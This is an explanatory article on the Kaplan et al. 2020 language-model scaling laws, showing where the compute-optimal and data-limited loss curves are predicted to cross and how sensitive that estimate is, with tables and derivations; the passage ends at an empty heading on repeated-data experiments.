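# The predicted crossing of compute-optimal and data-limited loss curves in language model scaling

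## What are the two loss curves, and how were they measured?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text, given the text before it. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to many training runs to describe how the model's prediction error falls as they use a larger network, more text or more computation. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published the best-known early laws in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020).

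Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that two of their laws conflict. One gives the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of computation, and the other gives the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of text. The two are compatible within the range of the experiments. But at about 10^4 petaflop/s-days, far more computation than the group had used in any run, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows for the text the model would be trained on. At least one of the laws must fail by that point.

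### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A model takes in text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary in the 2020 experiments had 50,257 entries, and a thousand words of ordinary web text came to about 1,400 tokens. At each position the model gives every entry a probability. Its loss there is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. "Loss" without further qualification means the average of this number over held-out text, which the model has not trained on, in nats per token. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits.)

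A model that spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8 nats. At a loss of 3 nats, the right token typically gets a probability of 1 in 20, and at 2 nats about 1 in 7. Even a small drop in loss, from 3.0 to 2.9, raises that typical probability by about a tenth.

A model's size, N, is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Kaplan and colleagues leave the embedding parameters, which turn tokens and their positions into lists of numbers the network can process, out of this count. Without the embedding parameters, models of different depths fall on a single trend.

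Two quantities describe the data in a training run. D is the number of distinct tokens in the training set, and tokens processed is the number the model is updated on, counting repeats. One pass over the training set is an epoch, so a run of four epochs on a billion distinct tokens has a D of one billion and processes four billion. The blog post *the scaling inconsistency* points out that tokens processed can exceed D but never fall below it, and the whole puzzle depends on this. A compute budget and a model size together determine the tokens processed, so they also cap the amount of distinct text the run can use.

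Training compute, C, is about 6 × N × tokens processed. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the factor of 6 by counting operations. For each token, each parameter takes two operations when the model makes its prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and four more when the training algorithm works backwards to find how the parameter should change. The estimate leaves out operations that grow in number with the length of the text passage, but these are a small share of the total for the models discussed here. Compute is usually measured in petaflop/s-days (PF-days). One PF-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates that training took 0.089 PF-days for the original 2017 Transformer and 79 for a large neural translation system.

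All the 2020 laws are power laws of the form L = (k/x)^a. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = a × (log k − log x), which is a straight line with slope −a on a plot with logarithmic axes. Every tenfold increase in x therefore cuts the loss by the same percentage. The constant k is the value of x at which the loss is 1 nat. It depends on how the tokenizer splits text, and Kaplan and colleagues attach no deeper meaning to it.

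### The experiments of 2020

The training text came from WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web pages linked in Reddit posts that had received at least three points. It holds 22.9 billion tokens, of which the researchers set aside 0.66 billion for testing. They used the rest to train Transformers, the architecture of the GPT models. The smallest model had 768 parameters and the largest had 1.5 billion. Most runs made 250,000 updates, each on 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, for a total of 131 billion tokens, or nearly six epochs. Training a model of 1.5 billion parameters this way would take about 14 PF-days of compute.

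With N held fixed, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 raised the loss by only a few percent, so the group could write a law for loss in terms of N alone. To find it, they trained models of many sizes on the full dataset, stopping close to convergence, the point at which further training barely reduces the loss. They saw no overfitting except perhaps in the very largest models, so they could treat the dataset's 22 billion tokens as a stand-in for unlimited data.

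To measure the data-limited curve, L(D), the researchers trained one large model on fixed subsets of WebText2 of different sizes. The model had 36 layers and a width of 1,280, or about 708 million parameters by their counting formula. On a small subset, the model sees the same text many times, and its loss on held-out text falls at first but eventually rises as it memorizes the training set. The researchers stopped each run when the held-out loss ceased to improve (early stopping) and recorded the loss at that point.

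The blog post treats L(D) as the lowest loss any model could reach with D tokens, given any amount of compute. The group measured only the loss they reached with 10% dropout, a standard method against overfitting that randomly disables part of the network at each update. They did not tune the dropout as the dataset shrank, and they warned that better methods against overfitting could change their results.

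The size of the test model also limits the evidence for L(D). By the fitted law for N, the loss of a model with 708 million parameters can't fall below about 2.4 nats, however much text it is trained on, and L(D) reaches that value at about 4.5 billion tokens. Beyond that point, the model's size would have limited the loss more than the amount of data, so the evidence for L(D) must come mainly from smaller subsets. Kaplan and colleagues report that their law for D holds over a little more than two orders of magnitude, compared with six for N and eight for compute. This narrower range is a reason for caution when extrapolating the law to a trillion tokens.

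The compute-optimal curve, L(C), gives the lowest loss that any of the models reached at each compute budget. To measure it, the researchers plotted learning curves, which show a model's loss over the course of training, for many models on the same axes, with compute along the bottom. Small models had the lowest loss at small budgets, and larger models overtook them as the budget grew. The researchers took the lowest loss at each budget and fitted a first law to these points, L = (1.6 × 10^7 / C)^0.057.

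They did not trust this version for extrapolation, because every run had used the same batch size. A batch is the set of tokens that the model processes before each update, about 524,000 in most of these runs. The training algorithm averages over the batch to estimate which way to move the parameters. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei explain in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) that the estimate from a small batch is mostly noise, so doubling the batch makes each update nearly twice as useful. With a very large batch, the estimate is almost exact, and doubling the batch wastes nearly all the added computation. The critical batch size marks the transition between these two cases. To reach a given loss, a run at that size needs twice the minimum number of tokens and twice the minimum number of updates.

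The critical batch size for the language models depended on the loss and not directly on N. It was roughly 2 × 10^8 / L^4.8 tokens, or about 250,000 tokens at a loss of 4 nats and a million at 3. The standard batch was therefore too large for weak models, and by this formula it wasted about two thirds of the compute at 4 nats and one third at 3. Kaplan and colleagues subtracted the waste to estimate the least compute that would have reached each loss. The correction shifts the models trained with the least compute furthest, which stretches the curve along the compute axis and lowers its exponent from 0.057 to 0.050. From here on, C in the compute law means this corrected compute.

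Kaplan and colleagues were not especially confident in the correction's formula at losses far outside the range they had explored, and the crossing lies outside that range. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured the critical batch size directly on two open models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. It found that the usual shortcut, which infers the critical batch size from the noise in the updates, gave values several orders of magnitude too low. This does not invalidate the 2020 fit, because Kaplan and colleagues had also used direct measurements.

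The three laws, with C in PF-days, are these:

| Law | What limits the model | Formula | Effect of a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| L(N) | Parameters | (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | Loss falls 16% |
| L(D) | Distinct tokens | (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | Loss falls 20% |
| L(C) | Compute, optimally spent | (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | Loss falls 11% |

The constants depend on how the fit is done. When the group fitted a single formula to N and D together, the exponent for data was 0.103 instead of 0.095. The fit was excellent except on the smallest subset, which had about 20 million tokens, so that an epoch lasted only 40 updates.

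### How the compute budget divides

Each point on the compute-optimal curve corresponds to a particular model size, so the curve also gives a rule for allocating a budget between a larger model and more tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size N grows as C^0.73. The number of tokens then grows as C^0.27, because compute is proportional to the product of parameters and tokens. With ten times the compute, the model should have about five times the parameters and train on only about twice the data. Almost all of the extra data goes into larger batches, so the number of updates hardly rises.

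This rule holds because large models reach any given loss after fewer tokens than small ones. For a fixed amount of compute, it is therefore better to train a larger model and stop early, while its loss is still falling. The group also used a formula for the learning curves to derive the optimal stopping point, which is a loss about 10% above the one the model would eventually reach. Compared with the more usual practice of training to within 2% of that final loss, stopping there takes 2.7 times as many parameters and 65% less compute to reach the same loss. The derivation predicts an exponent of about 0.054 for the compute law, close to the measured 0.050. This agreement is some evidence that the laws for size, training time and compute are consistent with one another, at least within the range of the data.

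Researchers have since replaced this rule with one in which parameters and data grow about equally, as Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) recount in *(Mis)Fitting*. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes the old exponent largely to the uncounted embedding parameters and the small size of the models. The predicted crossing, however, depends on the 2020 rule.

For a budget of 1 PF-day, near the top of the measured range, the allocation rule gives a model of 1.3 billion parameters trained for a single epoch on 20 billion distinct tokens. The predicted loss of this run is 2.66 nats according to L(C). According to L(D), the best loss attainable from 20 billion tokens, with a larger model and as many epochs as help, is 2.12 nats. The compute-optimal loss is thus about half a nat above the limit set by the data, so the two curves do not yet conflict.

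### No floor in the formulas

In all three formulas, the loss falls towards zero as N, D or C grows without limit. No real model's loss could fall that far, because a sentence can usually continue in more than one way. Even a perfect predictor, with the exact probability of each continuation, would often give the actual next word a probability well below one. Its average loss would be the entropy of the text, which is above zero.

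Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that their trends must eventually level off. They left out a constant term for the floor because they saw no sign that their models were getting near it. Later that year, many of the same researchers fitted similar curves to images, video and mathematics problems in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020). These curves did bend, and the researchers added a constant, the irreducible loss, which was about 3.1 nats per token for images of 8 by 8 pixels. They still fitted no constant for language, and even the results from GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, did not let them meaningfully estimate the entropy of text.

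When the loss is far above the floor, a power law with a small constant looks much like one without, and the 2020 data were not enough to tell them apart. Their extrapolations differ because a pure power law lowers the loss by the same 11% with every tenfold increase in compute, while a law with a floor lowers it by a smaller percentage each time.

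## Where do the curves cross, and how exact is the figure?

At a budget of 1 PF-day, the compute law gives a loss of 2.66 nats per token, and the data law gives a minimum of 2.12. Both values fall as the budget grows, but the first falls about twice as fast and eventually drops below the second. Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about 10^4 PF-days, with about 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. Small changes to the inputs of this calculation greatly change the estimated crossing point.

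### Putting both curves on one axis

L(C) depends on compute and L(D) depends on distinct tokens. To compare them, we need to know how many distinct tokens a compute-optimal run would use at each budget. Kaplan and colleagues assume that the run never repeats text. This is the most favourable assumption for the compute law, because any repetition would leave fewer distinct tokens and so raise L(D).

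The token count follows from the rule that compute is about 6 × N × tokens processed, with one adjustment. The C in the compute law is the minimum compute for a given loss, and a run at the critical batch size spends twice that. The number of distinct tokens is therefore

D = 2C / 6N

At 1 PF-day, where the best model size is 1.3 billion parameters, D is 2.2 × 10^10 tokens. Since N grows as C^0.73, D grows as C^0.27. In their summary of compute-efficient settings, the researchers round this to D = 2 × 10^10 × C^0.27, with C in PF-days.

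Putting this D into the data law gives the data limit as a function of compute:

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 = (2,700 / C^0.27)^0.095 = 2.12 × C^-0.0257

The small exponent in the data limit is the product of 0.27 and 0.095, which Kaplan and colleagues round to 0.03. Ten times the compute comes with only 1.9 times the text, which lowers the data limit by just under 6%. The compute law, L(C) = 2.66 × C^-0.050, falls 11% for the same increase in compute.

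### Solving for the crossing

The two expressions are equal when C^0.0243 = 2.66 / 2.12, or about 1.255. The base-10 logarithm of 1.255 is 0.0986. Dividing this by the difference between the exponents (0.02435 before rounding) gives 4.05, so C* is 10^4.05, or about 1.1 × 10^4 PF-days. At the crossing, the allocation rules give an N* of 1.2 × 10^12 parameters and a D* of 2.5 × 10^11 tokens, and both laws give a loss of 1.67 nats.

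| Compute, C (PF-days) | Distinct tokens in one epoch | Loss by the compute law | Lowest loss by the data law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 × 10^10 | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 6.9 × 10^10 | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10^11 | 1.88 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 2.4 × 10^11 | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 100,000 | 4.5 × 10^11 | 1.49 | 1.58 |

In the last row the laws contradict each other. The compute law predicts a loss of 1.49 nats for a run on 450 billion tokens, but under the data law no model can get below 1.58 with that much text. As *the scaling inconsistency* explains, the compute-optimal model would have to learn more in one epoch than any model could learn from the same text in any number of epochs.

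Three of the four published values agree with this calculation, but D* does not. Kaplan and colleagues give it as about 10^12 tokens, four times the 2.5 × 10^11 found here. Under their own data law, 10^12 tokens would allow a loss of 1.46 nats, well below the published 1.7. A loss limit of 1.7 nats corresponds to only 2 × 10^11 tokens. The published D* is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

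C* is also a minimum. The run that processes 2.5 × 10^11 tokens at the critical batch size would use about twice as much compute, around 2 × 10^4 PF-days. This difference matters when comparing C* with the compute used to train an actual model.

### Why the crossing is so unstable

Both laws are straight lines on a plot with logarithmic axes. Henighan and colleagues, who found the same conflict in image models, point out that two such lines are bound to intersect. The only exception is if the lines are exactly parallel, so the interesting question is where the curves cross.

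The crossing's location is the vertical gap between the lines at 1 PF-day divided by the difference between their slopes. Because the slopes differ by only 0.024, any error in the gap is multiplied by about 41. An error of 1% in the height of either line changes C* by a factor of 1.5, and an error of 6% changes it by a factor of ten. If the slopes differed by 0.5, a 6% error would move C* by only 12%. In the table above, the two predictions are never more than about 6% apart between 1,000 and 100,000 PF-days.

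Errors of this size are more likely to come from extrapolation than from random variation between training runs. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that runs differing only in their random seed vary by about 0.02 nats, which is around 1% at these losses. A fit averages over many runs, so this noise alone should not shift a whole line by several percent within the measured range. Beyond that range, an error of 0.01 in the data exponent changes the predicted loss by nearly 5% after a hundredfold increase in data.

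Even rounding moves the crossing noticeably. Replacing the rounded 2 × 10^10 tokens at 1 PF-day with 2.2 × 10^10 moves it from 1.1 × 10^4 to 1.7 × 10^4 PF-days. Rounding the data limit's exponent to 0.03, when the product is 0.0257, moves it from 1.1 × 10^4 to 8.5 × 10^4 PF-days.

### Other inputs, other answers

The next table repeats the calculation with one input changed at a time. Apart from the 5% changes and the halved token count, every alternative is a fit that the OpenAI researchers published.

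| Input changed | C* (PF-days) | N* (parameters) | D* (tokens) | L* (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the calculation above) | 1.1 × 10^4 | 1.2 × 10^12 | 2.5 × 10^11 | 1.67 |
| Data rule of 4 × 10^10 × C^0.26 | 1.1 × 10^5 | 6.1 × 10^12 | 8.1 × 10^11 | 1.49 |
| Data law from the joint fit | 2.6 × 10^5 | 1.2 × 10^13 | 5.8 × 10^11 | 1.42 |
| Half as many tokens | 7.5 × 10^2 | 1.6 × 10^11 | 6.0 × 10^10 | 1.91 |
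| Compute law from GPT-3 | 5.7 × 10^3 | 7.2 × 10^11 | 2.1 × 10^11 | 1.70 |
| Model-size exponent 5% higher | 3.5 × 10^3 | 6.8 × 10^11 | 1.3 × 10^11 | 1.77 |
| Model-size exponent 5% lower | 5.3 × 10^4 | 2.4 × 10^12 | 5.6 × 10^11 | 1.54 |

The first alternative comes from the passage where Kaplan and colleagues derive the crossing, which gives the data supply as 4 × 10^10 × C^0.26, about twice the amount in their summary table. Their fitted model size supports the smaller number, because getting 4 × 10^10 tokens at 1 PF-day would need a model with about 720 million parameters, and the fit gives 1.3 billion. The published C* of 10^4 also matches the smaller number, since the larger one gives a C* about ten times higher.

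The joint fit makes a bigger difference, and there is a fair argument for preferring it. To study model size and data together, the researchers trained models of six sizes, from about 393,000 to 708 million parameters, on subsets of the data, and fitted a single formula to all the results:

L(N, D) = [(6.4 × 10^13 / N)^(0.076/0.103) + 1.8 × 10^13 / D]^0.103

As N grows without limit, the first term disappears and leaves a data law, (1.8 × 10^13 / D)^0.103. The data law in the main calculation was fitted only to runs of the 708-million-parameter model, so it probably includes some loss caused by that model's limited size. The numbers are consistent with this. At a billion tokens, the main data law gives 2.82 nats, while the joint formula gives 2.81 for a 708-million-parameter model and 2.74 for an unlimited one. If L(D) is supposed to be the limit for a model of any size, the joint fit is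 arguably the better estimate. It puts the crossing more than twenty times further out, although the two data laws differ by only 7% at 2.5 × 10^11 tokens.

An exponent has to be used with the constant from the same fit. Combining the joint fit's exponent of 0.103 with the original constant of 5.4 × 10^13 would put the crossing at 1,600 PF-days, and combining the original exponent with the joint fit's constant would put it at about 800,000. A change in the exponent can compensate for a poor constant. For example, *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports refitting the joint formula 900 times, and in 183 of those fits the optimizer left both constants almost at their starting values and moved only the exponents. This does not show that the 2020 fit went wrong in the same way, but it is a reason not to read much into any one of the four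 fitted numbers.

Halving the token count moves the crossing earlier, to about 750 PF-days. Strictly, the data law should use this smaller count, because the compute law gives the loss reached with the minimum compute, and training with small batches reaches that loss with half the tokens needed at the critical batch size. Henighan and colleagues leave out the factor of two in their version for images. Kaplan and colleagues include it, which assumes more training data and makes the crossing later. This is one reason to take seriously their wording that the laws must fail "at or before" the crossing.

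The GPT-3 row uses a later compute law, (3.47 × 10^8 / C)^0.048, which Henighan and colleagues report from the GPT-3 training runs. Its slightly shallower slope would push the crossing further out, but the line is also 3% lower at 1 PF-day, which has a larger effect and brings the crossing closer. The comparison is a little inexact because the GPT-3 models processed passages twice as long and trained on a somewhat different mix of text. The researchers estimate that these differences change the loss by less than about 2%, but a 2% change would move the crossing by a factor of 2.3.

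The last two rows change only the exponent of 0.73 and keep the model size at 1 PF-day fixed. Henighan and colleagues shaded a band of this width on their plot for images to show that the projections are "extremely sensitive" to the trends. For language, a band of 5% either way covers a factor of 15 in compute. The true error may well be larger than 5%. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* simulated 20 models, ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, using a later loss formula that implies parameters and data should grow about equally. When it counted parameters as the 2020 group did, it recovered an exponent close to 0.73, but only as a local slope over that range of sizes. Extending that slope to 10^12 parameters assumes that it stays constant over nearly three more orders of magnitude.

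The crossing point also depends on the batch-size correction. With the uncorrected compute law and everything else unchanged, the curves would meet at about 500 PF-days.

Kaplan and colleagues call the values "highly uncertain" and say they could vary by an order of magnitude in either direction, depending on the exact exponents. For compute, that means 10^3 to 10^5 PF-days. Most of the single changes above keep C* within or close to this range, but the joint fit takes it beyond the range, and combining the joint fit with the larger data rule gives 3.3 × 10^6 PF-days. The range therefore looks too narrow, particularly on the high side.

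The loss at the crossing is far more stable. C* varies by a factor of 350 in the table, but L* only ranges from 1.42 to 1.91 nats, because a line that is nearly flat changes little in height even over a long distance. Anyone using the prediction should have more confidence in the loss, and much less in the compute or the number of parameters. (The researchers also suggested that L* might estimate the entropy of text, which is a separate claim.)

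Kaplan and colleagues imagine adding random tokens to every passage. No model could predict these tokens, so they would raise both curves by the same constant, and the curves would still cross at the same compute, C*, but at a higher loss. However, if the measured losses already include a hidden floor, fitting a pure power law to them gives the wrong exponent, and C* depends heavily on the exponents.

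### Too little data to avoid overfitting

The same passage contains a second mismatch, between the data a compute-optimal run uses and the data its model would need to avoid overfitting. Kaplan and colleagues measure overfitting as the percentage by which a model's loss, after training on D tokens with early stopping, exceeds the loss the same model would reach with unlimited data. They wanted to keep this excess within the variation between random seeds, about 0.02. From the joint formula, they found that this requires

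D ≥ 5,000 × N^0.74

The exponent 0.74 is the ratio of 0.076 to 0.103. If D grows as N^0.74, the two bracketed terms of the joint formula shrink at the same rate, so the percentage by which limited data raises the loss stays constant. By this rule, the 22 billion tokens of WebText2 are enough for models with up to about a billion parameters.

The compute-optimal model size grows as C^0.73, so the data needed grows as C^0.54, but the data from one epoch of compute-optimal training grows only as C^0.27 (C^0.26 in the group's other version). At 1 PF-day, the model needs 2.8 × 10^10 tokens and gets 2 × 10^10, a modest shortfall. At the crossing, it needs 4.3 × 10^12 tokens and gets 2.5 × 10^11, about one seventeenth of the requirement.

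Kaplan and colleagues call this overfitting because, by their measure, a model can overfit even when it sees each token only once. They remark that this is odd.

The shortfall does little harm at first. The data requirement applies to models trained nearly to convergence, but a compute-optimal run stops while its loss is still about 10% above the converged level. By the joint formula, the lack of data raises the lowest loss the model can reach by about 3% at 1 PF-day, 10% near 400 PF-days, and 18% at the crossing, 1.1 × 10^4 PF-days. Beyond 400 PF-days, if the formula holds that far, no number of epochs on the available text would bring the model within 10% of its unlimited-data loss, so the stopping rule could no longer be followed. The figure of 400 depends on the same fragile extrapolation as the crossing.

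Both mismatches arise because the data grows slowly. If the number of distinct tokens grew as C^0.54, the data limit would fall as C^-0.051, almost exactly the slope of the compute law, so the two lines would be nearly parallel and the crossing would disappear. But the compute budget is too small to train a model of the prescribed size on that many tokens. Training 1.2 × 10^12 parameters on 4.3 × 10^12 tokens would take about 3.5 × 10^5 PF-days, some 17 times the compute of the run at the crossing.

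## Why do two laws fitted to similar models contradict each other?

Both laws apply to every one-epoch run, meaning a run that never repeats any text. The compute law should predict the run's loss because the model never runs short of new data. The data law gives the lowest loss that the run's D distinct tokens allow. Past the crossing, the compute law predicts a loss below that minimum, so the two laws cannot both be right.

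### Why one pass should not beat many

The data law describes the lowest held-out loss from runs that could repeat their text for as long as it helped. Any such run could have stopped after its first epoch, so its recorded loss cannot be higher than the loss at that point. A single pass over the same text can therefore at best match the loss given by the data law.

Observed learning curves fit this reasoning. When Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 300 million parameters on data subsets of different sizes, the held-out loss typically followed the curve of a run with unrestricted data, then rose away from it as the model overfitted. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) derives the same pattern in a simplified, exactly solvable model, where early training follows the one-pass curve and the effect of reusing data builds up later.

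Strictly, the argument holds only for runs of the same model with the same settings. The model at the crossing is over a thousand times larger than the one used to fit the data law, so the two laws contradict each other only if a larger model or better settings would not lower L(D) much.

The two laws also predict different gains from extra text. Along the compute-optimal curve, the loss falls as C^-0.050 while the text grows as C^0.27, so the loss falls as D^-0.185. Under the data law, which gives the lowest loss possible with a given amount of text, the loss falls only as D^-0.095. The compute-optimal loss can fall about twice as fast for a while because it starts far above this limit. More text lowers the limit, and larger models also close the gap to it, but once the gap is closed, the loss can fall only as fast as the limit does.

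We can see how quickly the gap closes by calculating how much text a model would need, under the data law, to reach the loss that the compute law predicts.

| Compute (PF-days) | Distinct tokens used in one epoch | Tokens needed for the same loss by the data law | Needed as a share of used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 × 10^10 | 1.8 × 10^9 | 9% |
| 100 | 6.9 × 10^10 | 2.1 × 10^10 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10^11 | 7.0 × 10^10 | 54% |
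| 10,000 | 2.4 × 10^11 | 2.3 × 10^11 | 97% |
| 100,000 | 4.5 × 10^11 | 7.8 × 10^11 | 175% |

At 1 PF-day, the run uses eleven times the minimum amount of text needed to reach its loss. At 100,000 PF-days, the model would have to learn as much from one pass over 450 billion tokens as it could from 780 billion with the best possible training.

### The learning-curve law fails for large models

The reason to expect the compute law to continue comes from another 2020 formula, which gives a model's loss partway through training. Kaplan and colleagues fitted it to their learning curves, leaving out the warm-up period at the start of each run:

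L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10^13 / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

S is the number of optimizer steps (parameter updates). The first term is the loss the model would eventually reach, and the second is how far its loss still has to fall. The second term does not contain N, so after the same number of steps, a small model and a large one are equally far above their final losses.

The formula also has no variable for the number of distinct tokens, because the researchers treated their full dataset as unlimited. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant (2026) similarly criticizes the loss formula that became standard after 2022 for not distinguishing the number of examples a model sees from the number of distinct examples available.

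At the crossing, the compute-optimal run has N = 1.2 × 10^12 parameters and S is about 7,000. The formula gives a loss of 1.36 + 0.39 = 1.75 nats, close to the 1.67 nats that the other two laws give. If N grows without limit while S stays the same, the first term vanishes and the predicted loss falls to about 0.4 nats, below the minimum of 1.67 nats that the data law allows.

The figure of 0.4 exaggerates the conflict, however, because S is the minimum number of steps, which a run achieves only with batches far above the critical batch size. The critical batch size rises steeply as the loss falls. By the 2020 fits, reaching a loss of 0.4 nats would take at least 10^14 tokens, hundreds of times more than the run at the crossing uses.

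A fairer comparison holds the tokens fixed. For an infinitely large model, the learning-curve law says that reaching a loss L takes at least 2,100 / L^1.32 steps. The critical batch size is 2.1 × 10^8 / L^4.76 tokens. The product of the two is the smallest number of tokens that can reach that loss, 4.4 × 10^11 / L^6.08. Solving for L gives a one-pass law for an infinitely large model:

L = (4.4 × 10^11 / D)^0.165

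This gives 1.1 nats at the crossing's 2.5 × 10^11 tokens, which is still far below 1.67. So if the data law is even roughly right, the learning-curve law must fail for large enough N.

This conflict starts well before the crossing. The one-pass law falls below the data law at about 6 × 10^8 tokens, within the range of the 2020 experiments. At 22 billion tokens, the size of WebText2, it predicts a loss of 1.64 nats, below the data law's minimum of 2.10. The researchers could not have seen the conflict in their runs because their models were too small. At 22 billion tokens, the learning-curve law falls below the data law only for models above about 6 × 10^11 parameters, 400 times the size of the largest they trained.

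Kaplan and colleagues derive an equation for oversized models from this formula, but warn that the equation "should not be trusted for very large models" because it holds only after the initial phase of training. The run at the crossing would make about 14,000 updates at the critical batch size, compared with 250,000 in most of the 2020 runs. The extrapolation therefore relies on the early part of training, where the formula fits worst.

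### Learning curves for images and for GPT-3

Henighan and colleagues studied how learning curves change as models grow. They shrank about 10^8 web images to 8 × 8 or 16 × 16 pixels and trained Transformers to predict them one token at a time. Each pixel has three tokens, one per colour, so an image has 192 or 768 tokens. Because the images were so small, the researchers could follow the loss close to its estimated floor. At 8 × 8, models with about a billion parameters came within a few nats per image of it.

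For each resolution, they plotted loss against tokens processed for models of many sizes. On the same axes they drew L(D), the early-stopped loss of models trained on a dataset of D tokens. All the learning curves lay above L(D), and the curves of larger models lay closer to it. The researchers note that with a perfect optimizer, the learning curve of a large enough model would coincide with L(D).

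They then plotted the same results against compute. For 16 × 16 images, the best model size was about 2.8 × 10^8 × C^0.74, so doubling the data takes about 15 times the compute. On this plot, L(D) falls slowly and the extrapolated L(C) crosses it, as it does for language. The crossing moves so much when the model-size exponent changes by 5% because tokens grow as C^0.26, and raising 0.74 by 5% lowers the token exponent by 14%.

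The two straight lines must meet somewhere, so Henighan and colleagues conclude only that L(D), L(C) or the trend in the best model size has to break down by that point.

The image crossing has an extra source of error. The researchers subtracted the irreducible loss from each curve to get straight lines, but the two fits gave different values for it. At 16 × 16, the data fit gave 2,013 nats per image and the compute fit gave 2,023. This 10-nat difference is only 0.5% of the total loss, but it is large compared with the 43 nats of reducible loss that the compute law predicts at 1 PF-day. The plotted crossing is therefore only a rough guide to where the total losses would meet.

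The researchers made the same plot against tokens for GPT-3, whose largest version has 175 billion parameters. The largest model again came closest to L(D). But this time they estimated L(D) from the 2020 law, allowing a 2% error for the differences in text and passage length. They also had to extrapolate, since GPT-3 processed 300 billion tokens and WebText2 has only 23 billion.

For a run of GPT-3's size, the compute law fitted to the GPT-3 models predicts a loss of 1.73 nats, roughly 6% above the limit of 1.64 that the data law gives for 300 billion distinct tokens. The blog post *the scaling inconsistency* counts only about 238 billion of the tokens as distinct, because the training run repeated some sources. That raises the limit to 1.67 and narrows the gap to about 4%. So GPT-3 was probably close to the estimated limit, but the plot does not show that the model had reached it.

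### The hypothesis that one epoch becomes enough

Henighan and colleagues say they do not know how the inconsistency resolves, but they suggest a plausible answer. Training would become more efficient as models and datasets grow, until the learning curves merge with L(D) and a second epoch brings no benefit. Near the crossing, the compute-optimal curve would bend and then follow L(D).

On this view, the data law holds and the compute law fails, because the compute law is steep only as a result of smaller models needing more than one epoch to get the most out of their data, an inefficiency that gradually disappears as models grow. The best division of compute might change too. The researchers' median estimate was that data should grow as N^0.4, but they suggest that it might eventually have to grow at the rate needed to avoid overfitting, which is closer to N^0.74 for language.

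The measured learning curves of larger models are closer to L(D), but the merging and the bend are conjectures. A curve that moves towards L(D) might reach it or level off above it.

Nostalgebraist's post *the scaling inconsistency* explains the hypothesis in terms of information. A finite dataset contains a finite amount that a model can learn, and L(D) measures that amount. Each time a model updates on a token, it extracts some fraction of the information in it, and larger models extract a larger fraction. While the fraction is small, extracting more information by enlarging the model takes less compute than processing more text, so the 2020 rule puts most of the compute into parameters. Once the first pass extracts nearly everything, a larger model can add very little, and further improvement has to come from more text.

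The rise from 9% to 97% in the table above is one way to quantify this account. These percentages are only as accurate as the two laws they are derived from, and nobody had measured extraction per token directly.

According to the post, the 10% stopping rule fails because an efficient enough model would already be below that mark by the end of its first epoch. This step needs correcting, because the rule refers to the loss the model would reach with unlimited text, and a model short of text may never get that close. The rule fails either way, so the post's conclusion does not depend on this step.

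The 2020 formulas give some support to the idea that larger models need fewer epochs. Kaplan and colleagues derived a lower bound on how long a model should train on a limited dataset before stopping:

S_stop ≥ 2,100 / [L(N, D) − L(N, ∞)]^(1/0.76)

The term in brackets is the loss that the shortage of data adds. For the compute-optimal model at 1 PF-day, this term is about 0.06 nats, and the bound is about 14 epochs of training. At the crossing, the term is about 0.24 nats, and the bound is only about two epochs. The useful number of epochs therefore seems to fall towards one. However, the bound uses the constants of the learning-curve law, which has to fail for large models, so the estimate at the crossing is much less reliable than the one at 1 PF-day.

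### Komatsuzaki's case for a single epoch

When Henighan and colleagues describe the point where extra epochs stop helping, they cite an earlier argument for training on each example once. Komatsuzaki (2019) noted in *One Epoch Is All You Need* that researchers had trained the original GPT for 100 epochs and Google's BERT for 40. Komatsuzaki argued for gathering a larger dataset and going through it once, since internet text is easy to collect. The model then sees more varied examples and can't overfit by seeing the same one again.

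Komatsuzaki tested this with a Transformer of 45 million parameters on a benchmark of news sentences. One run went through 45 million tokens ten times and the other went through 450 million tokens once, each making 65,000 updates. The one-epoch run matched the best loss of the ten-epoch run after about 20,000 updates, a speedup of 3.3 times. The speedup was the same for a model with 128 million parameters, but only 1.9 times for one with 18 million. Dropout only slowed the one-epoch runs.

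This is good evidence that fresh text beats repeated text when the compute is the same. But the merging hypothesis requires that a second pass over the same text add nothing. At this small scale, repeated passes did help, since the 45-million-parameter model reached its best loss on the smaller dataset only at the end of the tenth epoch.

Komatsuzaki also found that loss in one-epoch training fell as a power law with an exponent of about 0.067. In 2017, Hestness and colleagues had found nearly the same exponent for models trained on subsets of the same benchmark for as many epochs as they needed to reach their best loss. If the exponents are equal, the one-epoch and multi-epoch curves are parallel and never merge. But the two studies used very different vocabularies and model sizes, so this comparison is only suggestive.

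### Later experiments with repeated data

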